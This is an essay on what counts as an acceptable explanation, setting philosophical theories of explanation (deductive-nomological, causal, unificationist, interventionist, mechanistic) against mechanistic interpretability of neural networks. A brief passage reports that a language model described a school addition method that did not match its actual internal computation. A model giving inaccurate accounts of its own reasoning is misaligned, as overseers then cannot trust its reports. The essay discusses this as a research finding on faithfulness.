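# What counts as an acceptable explanation of a complex system: philosophical criteria and their use on neural networks

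## What is being explained when people explain a neural network?

In the philosophy of science, an explanation answers why something happened, or why things of that kind keep happening. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what such an answer must contain. This debate now matters for neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and a good deal of scientific software, because nobody writes the rules by which these programs work. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. A mechanism here is a set of parts whose organised activities produce some behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by these internal causes, rather than by patterns in its inputs and outputs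 alone.

### Explanation and its neighbours

Modern discussion starts with a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who split an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the sentence that describes the phenomenon to be explained, and the explanans is the set of sentences offered to account for it. The phenomenon can be a single event or a regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* takes examples of both from Hempel and Oppenheim. The event is that the oars of a rowboat look bent in the water on a particular occasion, and the regularity is that light conforms to the law of refraction.

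People who work on neural networks have borrowed this vocabulary but use it more loosely. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, the explanandum can be a network's classification of an image, and the explanans a heatmap that highlights the important parts of that image. A heatmap is not a sentence, and it may only show where the important parts are rather than answer a why-question.

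A description can be accurate without explaining anything. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a bird guidebook, which correctly describes what a species looks like but doesn't explain why it looks or behaves that way. Similarly, a table of a network's scores on a thousand test questions can be accurate without explaining why the network got those scores.

Prediction is harder to separate from explanation, and some philosophers have tied the two closely together, but people can predict things they cannot explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine someone who has noticed that ice cream sells well on days with shark attacks and can therefore predict above-average sales with 85% confidence whenever a newspaper reports an attack. The attacks do not cause the sales, and hot weather probably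 accounts for both.

A request for an explanation can also be a request for justification. When a manager asks an employee to explain a decision, the manager often wants to know why it was right rather than what caused it. In 1983, Swartout distinguished explaining what a program does from justifying why its behaviour is appropriate, as *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recounts. Justification requires the knowledge and reasoning that went into building the program. For a neural network, that reasoning usually doesn't exist, because no person worked out the rules.

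### Why this rather than that?

Even a simple why-question has an unstated alternative, which philosophers call the foil, and the same words with a different foil make a different question. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and is supposed to have answered that banks are where the money is. The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

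Which causes explain an event depends on the foil, the case it is contrasted with. *Making a Difference*, by the philosopher Lipton, gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Both are causes of the same famine. On Lipton's account, explaining a contrast requires citing a cause that made the difference between the two cases. Typically, that cause is present where the effect occurred, and nothing corresponding to it is present in the other case. If the other countries had no food reserves either, India's lack of them would still be a cause of the famine, but it would not explain why the famine struck India rather than those countries. Lipton admits that this account is too simple. It works best when both cases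 actually occurred, but many foils are events that never happened.

Besch and Gerstenberg studied how listeners guess a foil that nobody has mentioned. They gave 200 people short stories followed by questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?". One group chose which alternative the questioner had in mind, and other groups judged the same alternatives in other ways. The choices correlated most strongly (0.82) with judgments of what could have happened instead, made by people who knew what did happen. The correlations were weaker for what people expected beforehand (0.58) and for similarity to the actual event (0.62). Participants picked from a short list, so the experiment doesn't show how people come up with a foil unaided. But people evidently settle on one from context, and a researcher who explains a network to a stranger may settle on a foil that the stranger did not intend.

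### How a neural network works

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, an introductory lesson, builds a small network that recognises handwritten digits and describes a neuron as "a thing that holds a number", in this case between 0 and 1. The number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. Neurons come in layers. Each neuron in the first layer takes the brightness of one part of the image, and each connection from there to the next layer has a weight, a number that can be positive or negative.

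A neuron further on multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. It then adds a constant of its own, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function that squeezes it back into the range from 0 to 1:

a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Suppose a neuron receives activations of 0.9 and 0.2 through weights of 2 and −1, and has a bias of −0.5. The total is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, which the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns into about 0.75. The next layer takes this value as an input and repeats the process. In the digit-recognition network in the walkthrough on visualrambling.space, the last layer has one neuron for each digit, and the one with the highest activation gives the network's answer.

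The weights come from training. For each example image, a program squares the differences between the network's output and the correct output and adds them up. The average over tens of thousands of examples is the cost, a measure of how wrong the network is overall. Gradient descent then works out how to adjust every weight and bias to lower the cost, makes a small change, and repeats. 3Blue1Brown's digit network has 13,002 weights and biases. The procedure includes no description of loops, strokes or anything else a person would mention in describing a 7.

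Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, work on the same principle with far more weights. They take in text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and output a probability for each token that might come next. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the transformer's layers as reading from and adding to a shared running list of numbers for each position in the text. Some parts of a layer mainly move information between positions, and others mainly transform it in place.

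### The vocabulary of parts and experiments

Explaining such a network by finding out what each neuron does mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input or task that a pattern of activations represents, and the pattern may be spread over many neurons.

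A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. They draw it as a wiring diagram, in which the nodes are components or features and the arrows show how information flows between them. The diagram is a hypothesis about the mechanism and needs to be tested.

Most of the tests are interventions, which change one part of a system to see what depends on it. In a network, this means overwriting some activations partway through a calculation and letting the later layers continue from the altered values.

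Ablation removes a part of the network or replaces its activation with an uninformative one. If the behaviour survives, the part may not have been needed, or another part may have compensated for its loss. A collapse in the behaviour shows that the part mattered in some way, but not what it did.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which the model completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model normally ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found activations standing for "rabbit" before the second line had begun, although they had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. When they subtracted that pattern, the model wrote a line ending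 in "habit" instead. When they put in a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

### Four things one might want explained

"Why does the network do that?" can have at least four different explananda, and an answer to one may be useless for another.

An explanation may concern a single output. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, it answered "Austin". They found that features for Texas became active while the model produced this answer, and that swapping them for features for California changed the output to "Sacramento", which suggests that the answer was not simply memorised. In Lipton's terms, the Texas features explain why the answer was Austin rather than Sacramento, but not why it was Austin rather than Houston. Explaining that would require looking at how the network handles the word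 "capital". The swap also does not establish the whole route from question to answer. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour by an intervention supports a much weaker claim than having identified its mechanism.

People also explain a network's general abilities. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish asking why a model made a particular decision from asking how it solved a general class of problems, and they regard the second question as the one that drives mechanistic interpretability. For sums such as 36 + 59, Anthropic found two parallel paths inside Claude, one that computes the approximate size of the answer and one that computes the last digit exactly. To explain addition, this account has to hold for other sums too. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually define an ability by a set of queries that exercise it, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers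 the network's performance on that set. The choice of queries therefore partly determines what is being explained, and a circuit that does well on one set could fail on a slightly different one.

One can also ask how training produced the ability. An answer might follow the network through successive stages of training, or identify the training examples that had the most influence. According to Barez and colleagues, methods that identify influential examples attribute the behaviour entirely to the training data and ignore the computation inside the network. That omission is not a defect if the question is where the ability came from.

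Finally, the thing being explained may lie outside the network. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a network that predicts protein structure better than any human-designed tool probably represents something about proteins that people do not yet know, and that studying it could teach them biology. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate the theory of the subject matter from the theory of networks for this reason. Researchers need only a little knowledge of proteins to begin interpreting a protein network, and they hope to learn more about proteins by doing so.

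The following chapters focus on explanations of single outputs and general abilities. They cover training and discoveries about the world only where these affect what counts as a good explanation of an output or ability.

### Full access without understanding

Unlike most scientists, researchers who study neural networks have complete data about them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how odd it is that these researchers know every weight, can observe every activation exactly, can repeat any experiment with the same result, and can intervene at any point in the calculation. They compare them to a biologist who knew every reaction in every cell of a body and the shape of every relevant molecule. Yet Barez and colleagues open their survey, which covers methods up to the middle of 2026, by stating that people do not understand how neural networks work.

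Someone can have complete information about a network's parts and still not know what matters. For any input, one can write out every multiplication and sum from the first layer to the last. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a trace is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. A reader could check the trace for the digit network by hand, through about thirteen thousand multiplications, and confirm that the neuron for 7 had the highest activation. But the reader still wouldn't know what about the image made the network classify it as a 7, or which changes to the image would have made it a 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count the trace as an explanation of how the calculation is carried out, but typically not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

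Claude's own account of addition has the opposite fault. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude how it had got 95 from 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. That description is easy to follow, and it justifies the answer, because the school method does give 95. But it does not match the two parallel paths that the researchers found inside the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations written by people, and learned to do sums separately, without any such guide.

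An explanation of a network therefore has to meet two demands that are in tension. It must be true to the network, as the full trace is, and clear to a person, as the story about carrying the 1 is. Philosophers and engineers call the first demand faithfulness. Researchers who study circuits try to meet both demands, but so far they fall somewhat short on each. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that even on short, simple prompts its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuit it produced for a prompt of a few dozen words.

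## Must an explanation cite laws, causes or mechanisms?

When the digit network classifies an image as a 7, the full trace of its calculation is a deduction of that answer from the image, the weights and biases, and the rules of arithmetic. Philosophers disagree about whether a sound deduction like this is enough for an explanation and, if not, what else is needed. Most have looked for a standard that holds for any audience, but on Bas van Fraassen's account, what counts as an answer depends partly on the context of the question.

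### Deduction from a law

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument. Its premises, the explanans, state particular conditions and general laws, and its conclusion is the explanandum. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain only true sentences, including general laws that the deduction needs. It must also have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, "lawful").

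Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms and expands first, leaving more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The facts about the thermometer and the water, together with the laws of thermal expansion and conduction, entail this drop and rise, so anyone who knew them beforehand could have predicted it. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether people make the argument before or after the event.

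Not every true generalisation counts as a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* (2003) illustrates this with two examples from Hempel. Gases expand when heated under constant pressure, and this helps explain why a particular heated gas expanded. But if every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald, we can deduce that a given member was bald without explaining why. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to define the difference between the two kinds of generalisation, and no later proposal has been generally accepted.

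The trace of the digit network clearly meets the requirements of logical deduction and truth. Whether it meets the other two depends on the explanandum. If the explanandum is that a certain formula gives a certain result for certain numbers, it is mathematics, and no experiment bears on it. If the explanandum is that a particular computer displayed a 7, the argument also needs the premise that this computer runs the network correctly, which depends on the laws of electronics. People who write out a trace leave all this unstated, but Hempel could have accepted the omission, because he held that everyday explanations often rely on laws tacitly. For example, he thought that someone who says an inkwell tipped over because a knee hit the desk is implying some regularity about knees, desks and inkwells. With the missing premises filled in, the trace is about as good an explanation as the 1948 model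 allows, because it shows that a 7 was to be expected with certainty.

### The flagpole and the pills

Two counterexamples persuaded many philosophers that a sound deduction from laws can fail to explain. The first concerns a flagpole. Light travels in straight lines, so a pole of height h casts a shadow of length h/tan θ on level ground when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. A 10-metre pole with the sun at 30° casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres. One can also use the same law to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. Both deductions meet Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements for an explanation, but the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height.

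Reverse deductions are just as easy in a network. The neuron in the worked example produced about 0.75. Someone who knows its weights, its bias and every incoming activation except the first, a, can deduce a from that output. The sigmoid function gives 0.75 only when the total is about 1.1, so 2a − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, and a = 0.9. The deduction is sound, but it doesn't explain why the neuron that supplied a had an activation of 0.9. That neuron's activation was calculated from its own inputs, before the 0.75 was produced.

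The second counterexample, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is about irrelevance. All males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant. John Jones is a male who regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The premises are true and the deduction uses them, but the pills have nothing to do with the outcome. Similarly, if a network recognises every clearly written 7, it also recognises every clearly written 7 whose file name begins with B, so one could "explain" a correct answer by citing the file name.

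The trace also contains many irrelevant premises, although they are harder to spot. When a pixel is black, its activation is 0, so the weights on its connections could have had any values without changing the output. In 3Blue1Brown's network, 12,544 of the 13,002 weights and biases belong to connections from pixels, and most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are black. The trace therefore lists thousands of weights that made no difference to this output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Salmon's remark that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". A common diagnosis of both counterexamples is that an explanation has to cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the other way round, and the pills do not cause Jones's failure to get pregnant.

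### Probabilities and processes

Salmon first tried to capture relevance with probabilities. Within a population A, a property C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if it changes the probability of that outcome:

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Birth control pills are relevant to whether a woman becomes pregnant but not to whether a man does, because his probability of pregnancy is 0 with or without them. To explain why a patient recovered quickly from a strep infection, one would divide patients into groups by every property that affects the chance of quick recovery, such as whether they took penicillin and whether their strain resists it. The explanation would then give the probability of quick recovery in each group and identify the patient's group.

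On this account, people can explain improbable events as well as probable ones. Suppose half of all patients recover quickly, but only 10% of untreated patients with a resistant strain do. If one of that 10% recovers quickly, Salmon would explain it with the same facts he would cite for a slow recovery. Hempel's model for statistical laws required an explanation to make the outcome highly probable, so he could explain only the slow recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests resolving this dispute by saying that statistical theories explain the probabilities and not the individual outcomes. That fits language models well, because the network computes probabilities for the next token and a separate step usually picks one at random according to them. The weights and the text may explain why a token had a probability of 10%, but not why it was picked.

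Salmon's procedure yields very little for the digit network because the network involves no chance. Each image has a probability of either 0 or 1 of being classified as a 7. Read literally, the procedure divides all images into those the network classifies as 7 and those it doesn't, and the explanation is that this image belongs to the first group. A useful explanation would describe that group in some other way, for instance by the strokes its images share, but the probabilities provide no way to find such a description.

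The most serious problem for the account was that different causal arrangements can produce the same probabilities. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. Once the pressure is known, the reading no longer affects the probability of the storm, and Salmon took this to show that the barometer is not a cause. But if the barometer reading changed the pressure, and the pressure then caused the storm, the probabilities could follow the same pattern.

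By 1984 Salmon had turned to physical processes. On his new account, a causal process can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it flies, whereas a distortion in a moving shadow disappears unless someone keeps distorting it. Explaining an event means tracing the causal processes that led to it and the interactions between them. If a cue strikes a billiard ball, which then strikes a second ball, we explain the second ball's motion by following the cue and the two balls through their collisions.

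Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that a billiard cue may also leave blue chalk on the first ball, which passes some of it to the second. The chalk and the momentum travel through the same processes and collisions. Only the momentum explains where the second ball goes, but the idea of carrying a mark doesn't distinguish momentum from chalk. Salmon conceded the point in 1997 and suggested adding statistical relevance back in, but he didn't work this out in detail.

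The trace of the digit network contains only numbers, not physical processes. A strict follower of Salmon would want to follow electric charges through a chip. One could relax this requirement and count a changed activation as a mark, since changing one pixel affects the later layers. But the change spreads through neurons whether or not they affect the answer, as the chalk does through the balls.

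Tracing a process can also give the wrong level of detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas that expands into a larger container. Even if someone could follow each of its 6 × 10²³ molecules, the result would leave out that almost any other starting arrangement would have led to the same final pressure. Similarly, tracing how a network classifies one image as a 7 doesn't show which other images it would also classify as a 7.

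### One pattern for many facts

Michael Friedman in 1974 and Philip Kitcher in 1989 argued instead that to explain facts is to unify them. For example, Newton showed that the same laws govern planets and falling objects, which reduced the number of separate facts that people had to accept. Kitcher made this idea more precise with argument patterns, templates for deductions with blanks to fill in. The best set of patterns uses as few templates as possible, tightly restricts what may go in the blanks, and still yields many conclusions. In his account, a deduction explains its conclusion if it follows a pattern in that set.

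Kitcher responds to the flagpole problem by arguing that people already explain the sizes of things by how they came about and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that deduces sizes from shadows would yield no new conclusions. Replacing the first pattern with it would lose many, because plenty of objects cast no usable shadow. Critics object that this makes the direction of explanation depend on the fact that some objects happen to cast no usable shadow. In Newtonian mechanics, one can deduce the future positions of the planets from their present state, and their present state from the future one, with the same laws and the same number of conclusions. The number of conclusions therefore gives no reason to prefer either deduction, yet most people think that only the first explains.

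The digit network's arithmetic unifies well in one respect, because a single pattern (multiply, add, squeeze) yields the activation of every neuron for every image and, with other weights, the outputs of every other network of that type. It does badly in another respect, because it takes 13,002 numbers as given and reduces none of them to anything simpler. Kitcher offered no general rule for trading off these considerations, so it is unclear whether the arithmetic counts as a good explanation on his account.

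Kitcher's account would have an odd consequence if a network's full arithmetic did unify more than a circuit does. To rule out irrelevant deductions like the one about the pills, Kitcher has to say that a less unified deduction explains nothing, rather than that it explains less well. A circuit that accounts only for how a network detects loops would then explain nothing, because the full arithmetic covers loops and everything else the network does. By the same reasoning, Galileo's law of falling bodies would have stopped explaining anything once Newton's more general laws were available, which is hard to accept. Economy also isn't enough for explanation. A statistician who finds one common factor behind ten intelligence tests can deduce all 45 correlations between the tests from ten numbers and still not know what causes anyone's performance.

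### What if things had been different?

James Woodward's interventionism (2003) holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must affect E only through C, as in a well-run randomised trial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation needs a true generalisation about how E depends on C, and the actual value of C. Together, these must imply both what happened and how E would have differed if C had been different. Woodward calls this answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

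This account handles both old counterexamples. If Jones stopped taking the pills, he still would not get pregnant. If someone shortened the shadow with a second lamp, the pole would stay the same height. The reverse deduction in the network also fails this test. Overwriting the later neuron's value of 0.75 leaves the earlier neuron at 0.9, but changing the earlier neuron from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the later one to about 0.38.

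Woodward also drops the demand for laws. A generalisation only has to hold under some range of interventions. Hooke's law, which relates the force of a spring to how far it stretches, fails when someone stretches the spring too far, but it still explains the spring's behaviour within its range. Dropping the demand for laws makes it much easier to explain particular networks, since a generalisation about one network's behaviour hardly looks like a law of nature.

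Of all the accounts so far, interventionism gives the strongest support to the trace, or more precisely to the weights and formulas behind it. The numbers for one image only record what happened, but anyone who has the weights can change a pixel, an activation or a weight, compute the new output, and so answer any what-if question about the calculation. Woodward and Hitchcock measure an explanation's depth by how much information of this kind it provides. By that measure, the weights would give a very deep explanation of why the network classified the image as a 7.

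Treating an explanation as better whenever it answers more questions seems too generous, because the most detailed description would then always be the best explanation. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have raised this objection. Woodward's more recent work includes a possible reply, that fine details can become irrelevant once coarser quantities are fixed. Given the temperature and pressure of a gas, the states of its individual molecules make almost no further difference to its large-scale behaviour.

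In the digit network, a researcher might find an internal quantity that tracks whether the image has a horizontal stroke at the top. Suppose that, once this quantity is fixed, the exact pixels make no further difference to whether the network answers 7 or 1. The researcher could then leave the pixels out of the explanation and still answer every what-if question about that contrast. A given network may not contain such quantities, so researchers have to look for them, and they can test candidates using the formal theory of causal abstraction.

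### Mechanisms and what belongs to them

Biologists often explain things without citing laws. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, observe that no law describes the regularities in how proteins bind to regions of DNA, but biologists explain a great deal by describing such binding. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce certain changes between a starting condition and a finishing one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, the first releases molecules that drift across the gap between the cells, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state. A complete description of a mechanism has no missing steps. A clinical trial may satisfy an interventionist by showing that a drug causes recovery, but a mechanist still wants to know the steps by which it does so.

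The trace of the digit network has no missing steps either. Its entities are neurons, and their activities of multiplying, adding and squeezing lead from the pixels to the answer. But it leaves out the neurons' functions. For Machamer and colleagues, a part's function is what its activity contributes to the working of the whole, as the heart's pumping contributes to the delivery of oxygen. The trace gives the value each neuron computed, but not what this contributed to recognising a 7.

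The trace also includes too much. By Craver's 2007 standard, a good explanation of this type describes "all and only the component entities, activities, properties, and organizational features" relevant to the phenomenon (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini, 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*). The trace leaves nothing out, but it contains thousands of weights that were irrelevant to this image.

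To decide which parts are relevant, Craver proposed a test that he called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it meets three conditions:

1. The component is a part of the system that shows the behaviour.
2. Some change to the component's activity changes the behaviour.
3. Some change to the behaviour changes the component's activity.

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when someone touches its head. To test whether a sensory neuron is part of the mechanism, a biologist could silence the neuron and see whether the worm still backs away, and could also touch the worm and see whether the neuron fires. Silencing a cell that only keeps the worm alive might also stop the worm from backing away, because a dead worm can't move, but that cell would not respond to the touch.

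The third condition is the problem. In Woodward's theory, an intervention changes a cause, which then changes a separate effect. But the neuron's firing is part of the worm's backing away, so nobody can change the whole behaviour first and wait for the change to reach its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that if Woodward's theory is taken as it stands, either no part is ever relevant to a mechanism in Craver's sense, or being a relevant part is a way of being a cause, which mechanists deny.

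In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich accepted that the test needed repair. They now treat a behaviour as a process with an input, such as the touch, and an output, such as the movement. An experimenter who seems to be manipulating the whole is really manipulating its input. On the revised view, a component is relevant if it lies causally between the input and the output. Baumgartner and Casini report that the new version is gaining support in various fields. However, *Rethinking interlevel experiments* objects that the repair gives up what was distinctive about the mechanists' view, because it replaces the relation of parts to a whole with ordinary intermediate causes.

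Both kinds of experiment are easy to run on a neural network. A researcher can change the input image and read a neuron's activation, or overwrite the activation and read the output. But if the explanandum is the digit network's exact output, nearly every neuron would pass the test, because even a tiny change to one activation slightly changes the totals in the next layer and, through them, the final numbers. The test is selective only for a coarser explanandum, such as why the network classified the image as a 7 rather than a 1, because most small changes do not alter the classification.

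### Do networks have the right kind of parts?

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2024) places interpretability research in the mechanist tradition and describes its method in the terms mechanists use for biology. Researchers break a system into parts and operations, match the operations to the parts, and sometimes reassemble them in a model to see whether it works.

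His best case for this is a 2021 study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They traced how earlier neurons feed into the curve-detecting neurons of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Simple edge detectors combined into detectors for lines and early curves, and these combined into curve detectors. The researchers then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this scheme, and the artificial curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. This is good evidence that the scheme is sufficient for detecting curves, but weaker evidence that the trained network works that way, since different mechanisms can produce similar responses. The second claim has further support because the researchers derived the scheme from the trained network's own connections.

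Some mechanists would object that a neural network isn't a mechanism, because it is a piece of mathematics that could run on many kinds of hardware, and a full mechanistic explanation should include the physical parts. Rabiza replies that an account of the network can serve as a mechanism sketch, which deliberately leaves out some of the structure. People who want to know why a program made a decision rarely need to know about voltages. He allows for exceptions where the hardware matters, such as a self-driving car whose processor is too slow for its image-recognition network.

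A more serious doubt is whether networks divide into parts that are useful in an explanation. Kathleen Creel argued in 2020 that a map of a program's components would not be enough when those components are "tiny, simple, and numerous", as neurons are. Rabiza answers that researchers no longer have to work with single neurons. In a 2023 study, Anthropic researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In a blind comparison, a human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. This answers the complaint that the units are meaningless, but a unit that is easy to interpret need not be a separate working part, and a list of 4,000 features does not yet describe how they are organised.

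Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that the field is looking for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense, but acknowledge that a network's obvious structural parts, including its neurons, often don't match meaningful roles. They therefore give up the idea that each network has one true decomposition. In biology, some scientists study organs and others study molecules, and neither are the body's only real parts. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This standard is reasonable, but if the parts depend on the purpose, mechanists must accept that Craver's requirement to include all and only the relevant parts depends on it too.

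Williams and colleagues note that some critics of the mechanist programme in neuroscience, including Woodward, accept causal explanations that describe no mechanism, and that the same criticism may apply to neural networks. Much of that debate depends on how broadly one defines "mechanism", but it still affects what an experiment shows. Suppose a researcher ablates a polysemantic neuron and the network stops recognising 7s. For an interventionist, this already explains part of the network's behaviour. A mechanist would also want to know that recognising 7s is the neuron's function, and the ablation can't settle that because it also disturbed everything else the neuron responds to.

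### Explanations without causes

Mathematics poses a challenge to all these causal accounts. In the eighteenth century, the city of Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and nobody managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Leonhard Euler showed that this was because walkers use two bridges each time they pass through an area, one to enter and one to leave, so only the areas where the walk begins and ends can have an odd number of bridges. The walk was impossible in Königsberg because all four areas had an odd number: one had five bridges and the others had three each.

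Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, argues that this explanation works by showing that success was impossible in a stronger sense than any causal law could make it, rather than by describing what caused each attempt to fail. If people had failed because someone threatened to shoot anyone who tried, the explanation would have been an ordinary causal explanation. Michael Strevens disagrees and treats the bridges' layout as a fact about the web of causal influences on the walkers.

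Craver and Povich, in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange has not accounted for the direction of such explanations. The flagpole example raises the same problem. If somebody in another city walked across every bridge exactly once, it would follow mathematically that at most two areas there had an odd number of bridges, but the walk would not explain the layout.

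Deducing a network's output from its weights seems similar to the Königsberg case. People can change the bridges or the weights, but once these are fixed, the result follows by mathematics alone. Philosophers disagree about whether such computational explanations are causal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Rescorla's work supports counting them as causal if they correctly describe how outputs change under interventions on inputs, while Mazviita Chirimuuta sees them as closer to non-causal explanations.

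Part of the disagreement may come from confusing why the function yields a 7 for this image with why a particular machine displayed a 7. Given its weights, the function could not have yielded anything else. But a computer with a faulty memory chip could run the same network on the same image and display a 1, so what the machine displayed has causes that are not part of the arithmetic.

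## What is the difference between having an explanation and understanding?

A child told by a parent that faulty wiring caused a house fire knows why the house burned down, but may have no idea how wiring can start a fire. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses this well-known case to separate knowing why something happened from understanding why. The parent's explanation is true, cites a cause and answers a what-if question, since the house would not have burned down if the wiring had been sound. An interventionist would accept it, so the child can have an explanation without understanding why the house burned down.

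Philosophers disagree about whether anything is missing and, if so, what. Some hold that understanding is just knowing a correct explanation, in which case the child understands a little. Others think it requires abilities that nobody can acquire just by being told something. The dispute affects what researchers have to show before they can say that people understand a neural network. A correct circuit diagram may be enough, or someone who has studied the diagram may also need to be able to use it.

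### The feeling that it makes sense

People rely on the feeling that something suddenly makes sense when they decide whether to accept an explanation, so it matters whether that feeling is any guide to the truth. Hardly any philosopher thinks that the feeling is the same thing as understanding.

Hempel did not think that explanation depended on a feeling of understanding. In their 1948 paper, he and Oppenheim considered the view that we explain other people's actions by empathising with them. They replied that a psychologist can explain and predict the behaviour of a patient with psychosis without being able to empathise with the patient, and that people who feel strong empathy with someone can still misjudge them completely. When Hempel did write about understanding, he said that an explanation lets us understand an event by showing that, given the laws and the circumstances, it was to be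 expected. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, suspects that even this account brings in some psychology. But on Hempel's model, whether an event was to be expected depends on the premises, not on what anyone feels.

Trout argues that the sense of understanding is a kind of confidence, produced partly by two well-documented biases. People tend to be more confident than their accuracy warrants, and once they know how something turned out, they tend to think they could have predicted it. He points out that the physician Galen must have found it satisfying to diagnose melancholy as an excess of black bile, and that alchemists surely felt the same about their theories. Darwin was also satisfied with his explanation of the origin of species, which was correct. Trout concludes that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

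Despite these examples, the feeling would still be some evidence that an explanation is true if people had it more often about true explanations than about false ones. A list of confident mistakes doesn't show whether they do. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, adds that Trout cites no studies specifically of explanation, and that other psychologists have criticised the research on general overconfidence that he relies on.

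### Zippers, locks and toilets

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil provided more direct evidence in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. According to Ylikoski, they re-rated their initial knowledge after each of these tasks.

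The ratings fell substantially, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew. A later calculation from two of the studies put the effect at about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't account for the whole effect. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Keil notes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that people trying to explain a cylinder lock or a flush toilet may come up with only one or two correct components.

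Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand things, and some of these seem likely to affect people who study neural networks. People mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it, and a reader looking at a circuit diagram could easily do the same. They also learn what a part is for and assume they know how it works. Someone who hears that a feature stands for Texas may feel that they understand the feature, without knowing how the network computes it or what later layers do with it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people can also confuse knowing how to operate something with knowing how its parts interact, so someone who is good at getting useful answers from a chatbot may overestimate how well they understand it.

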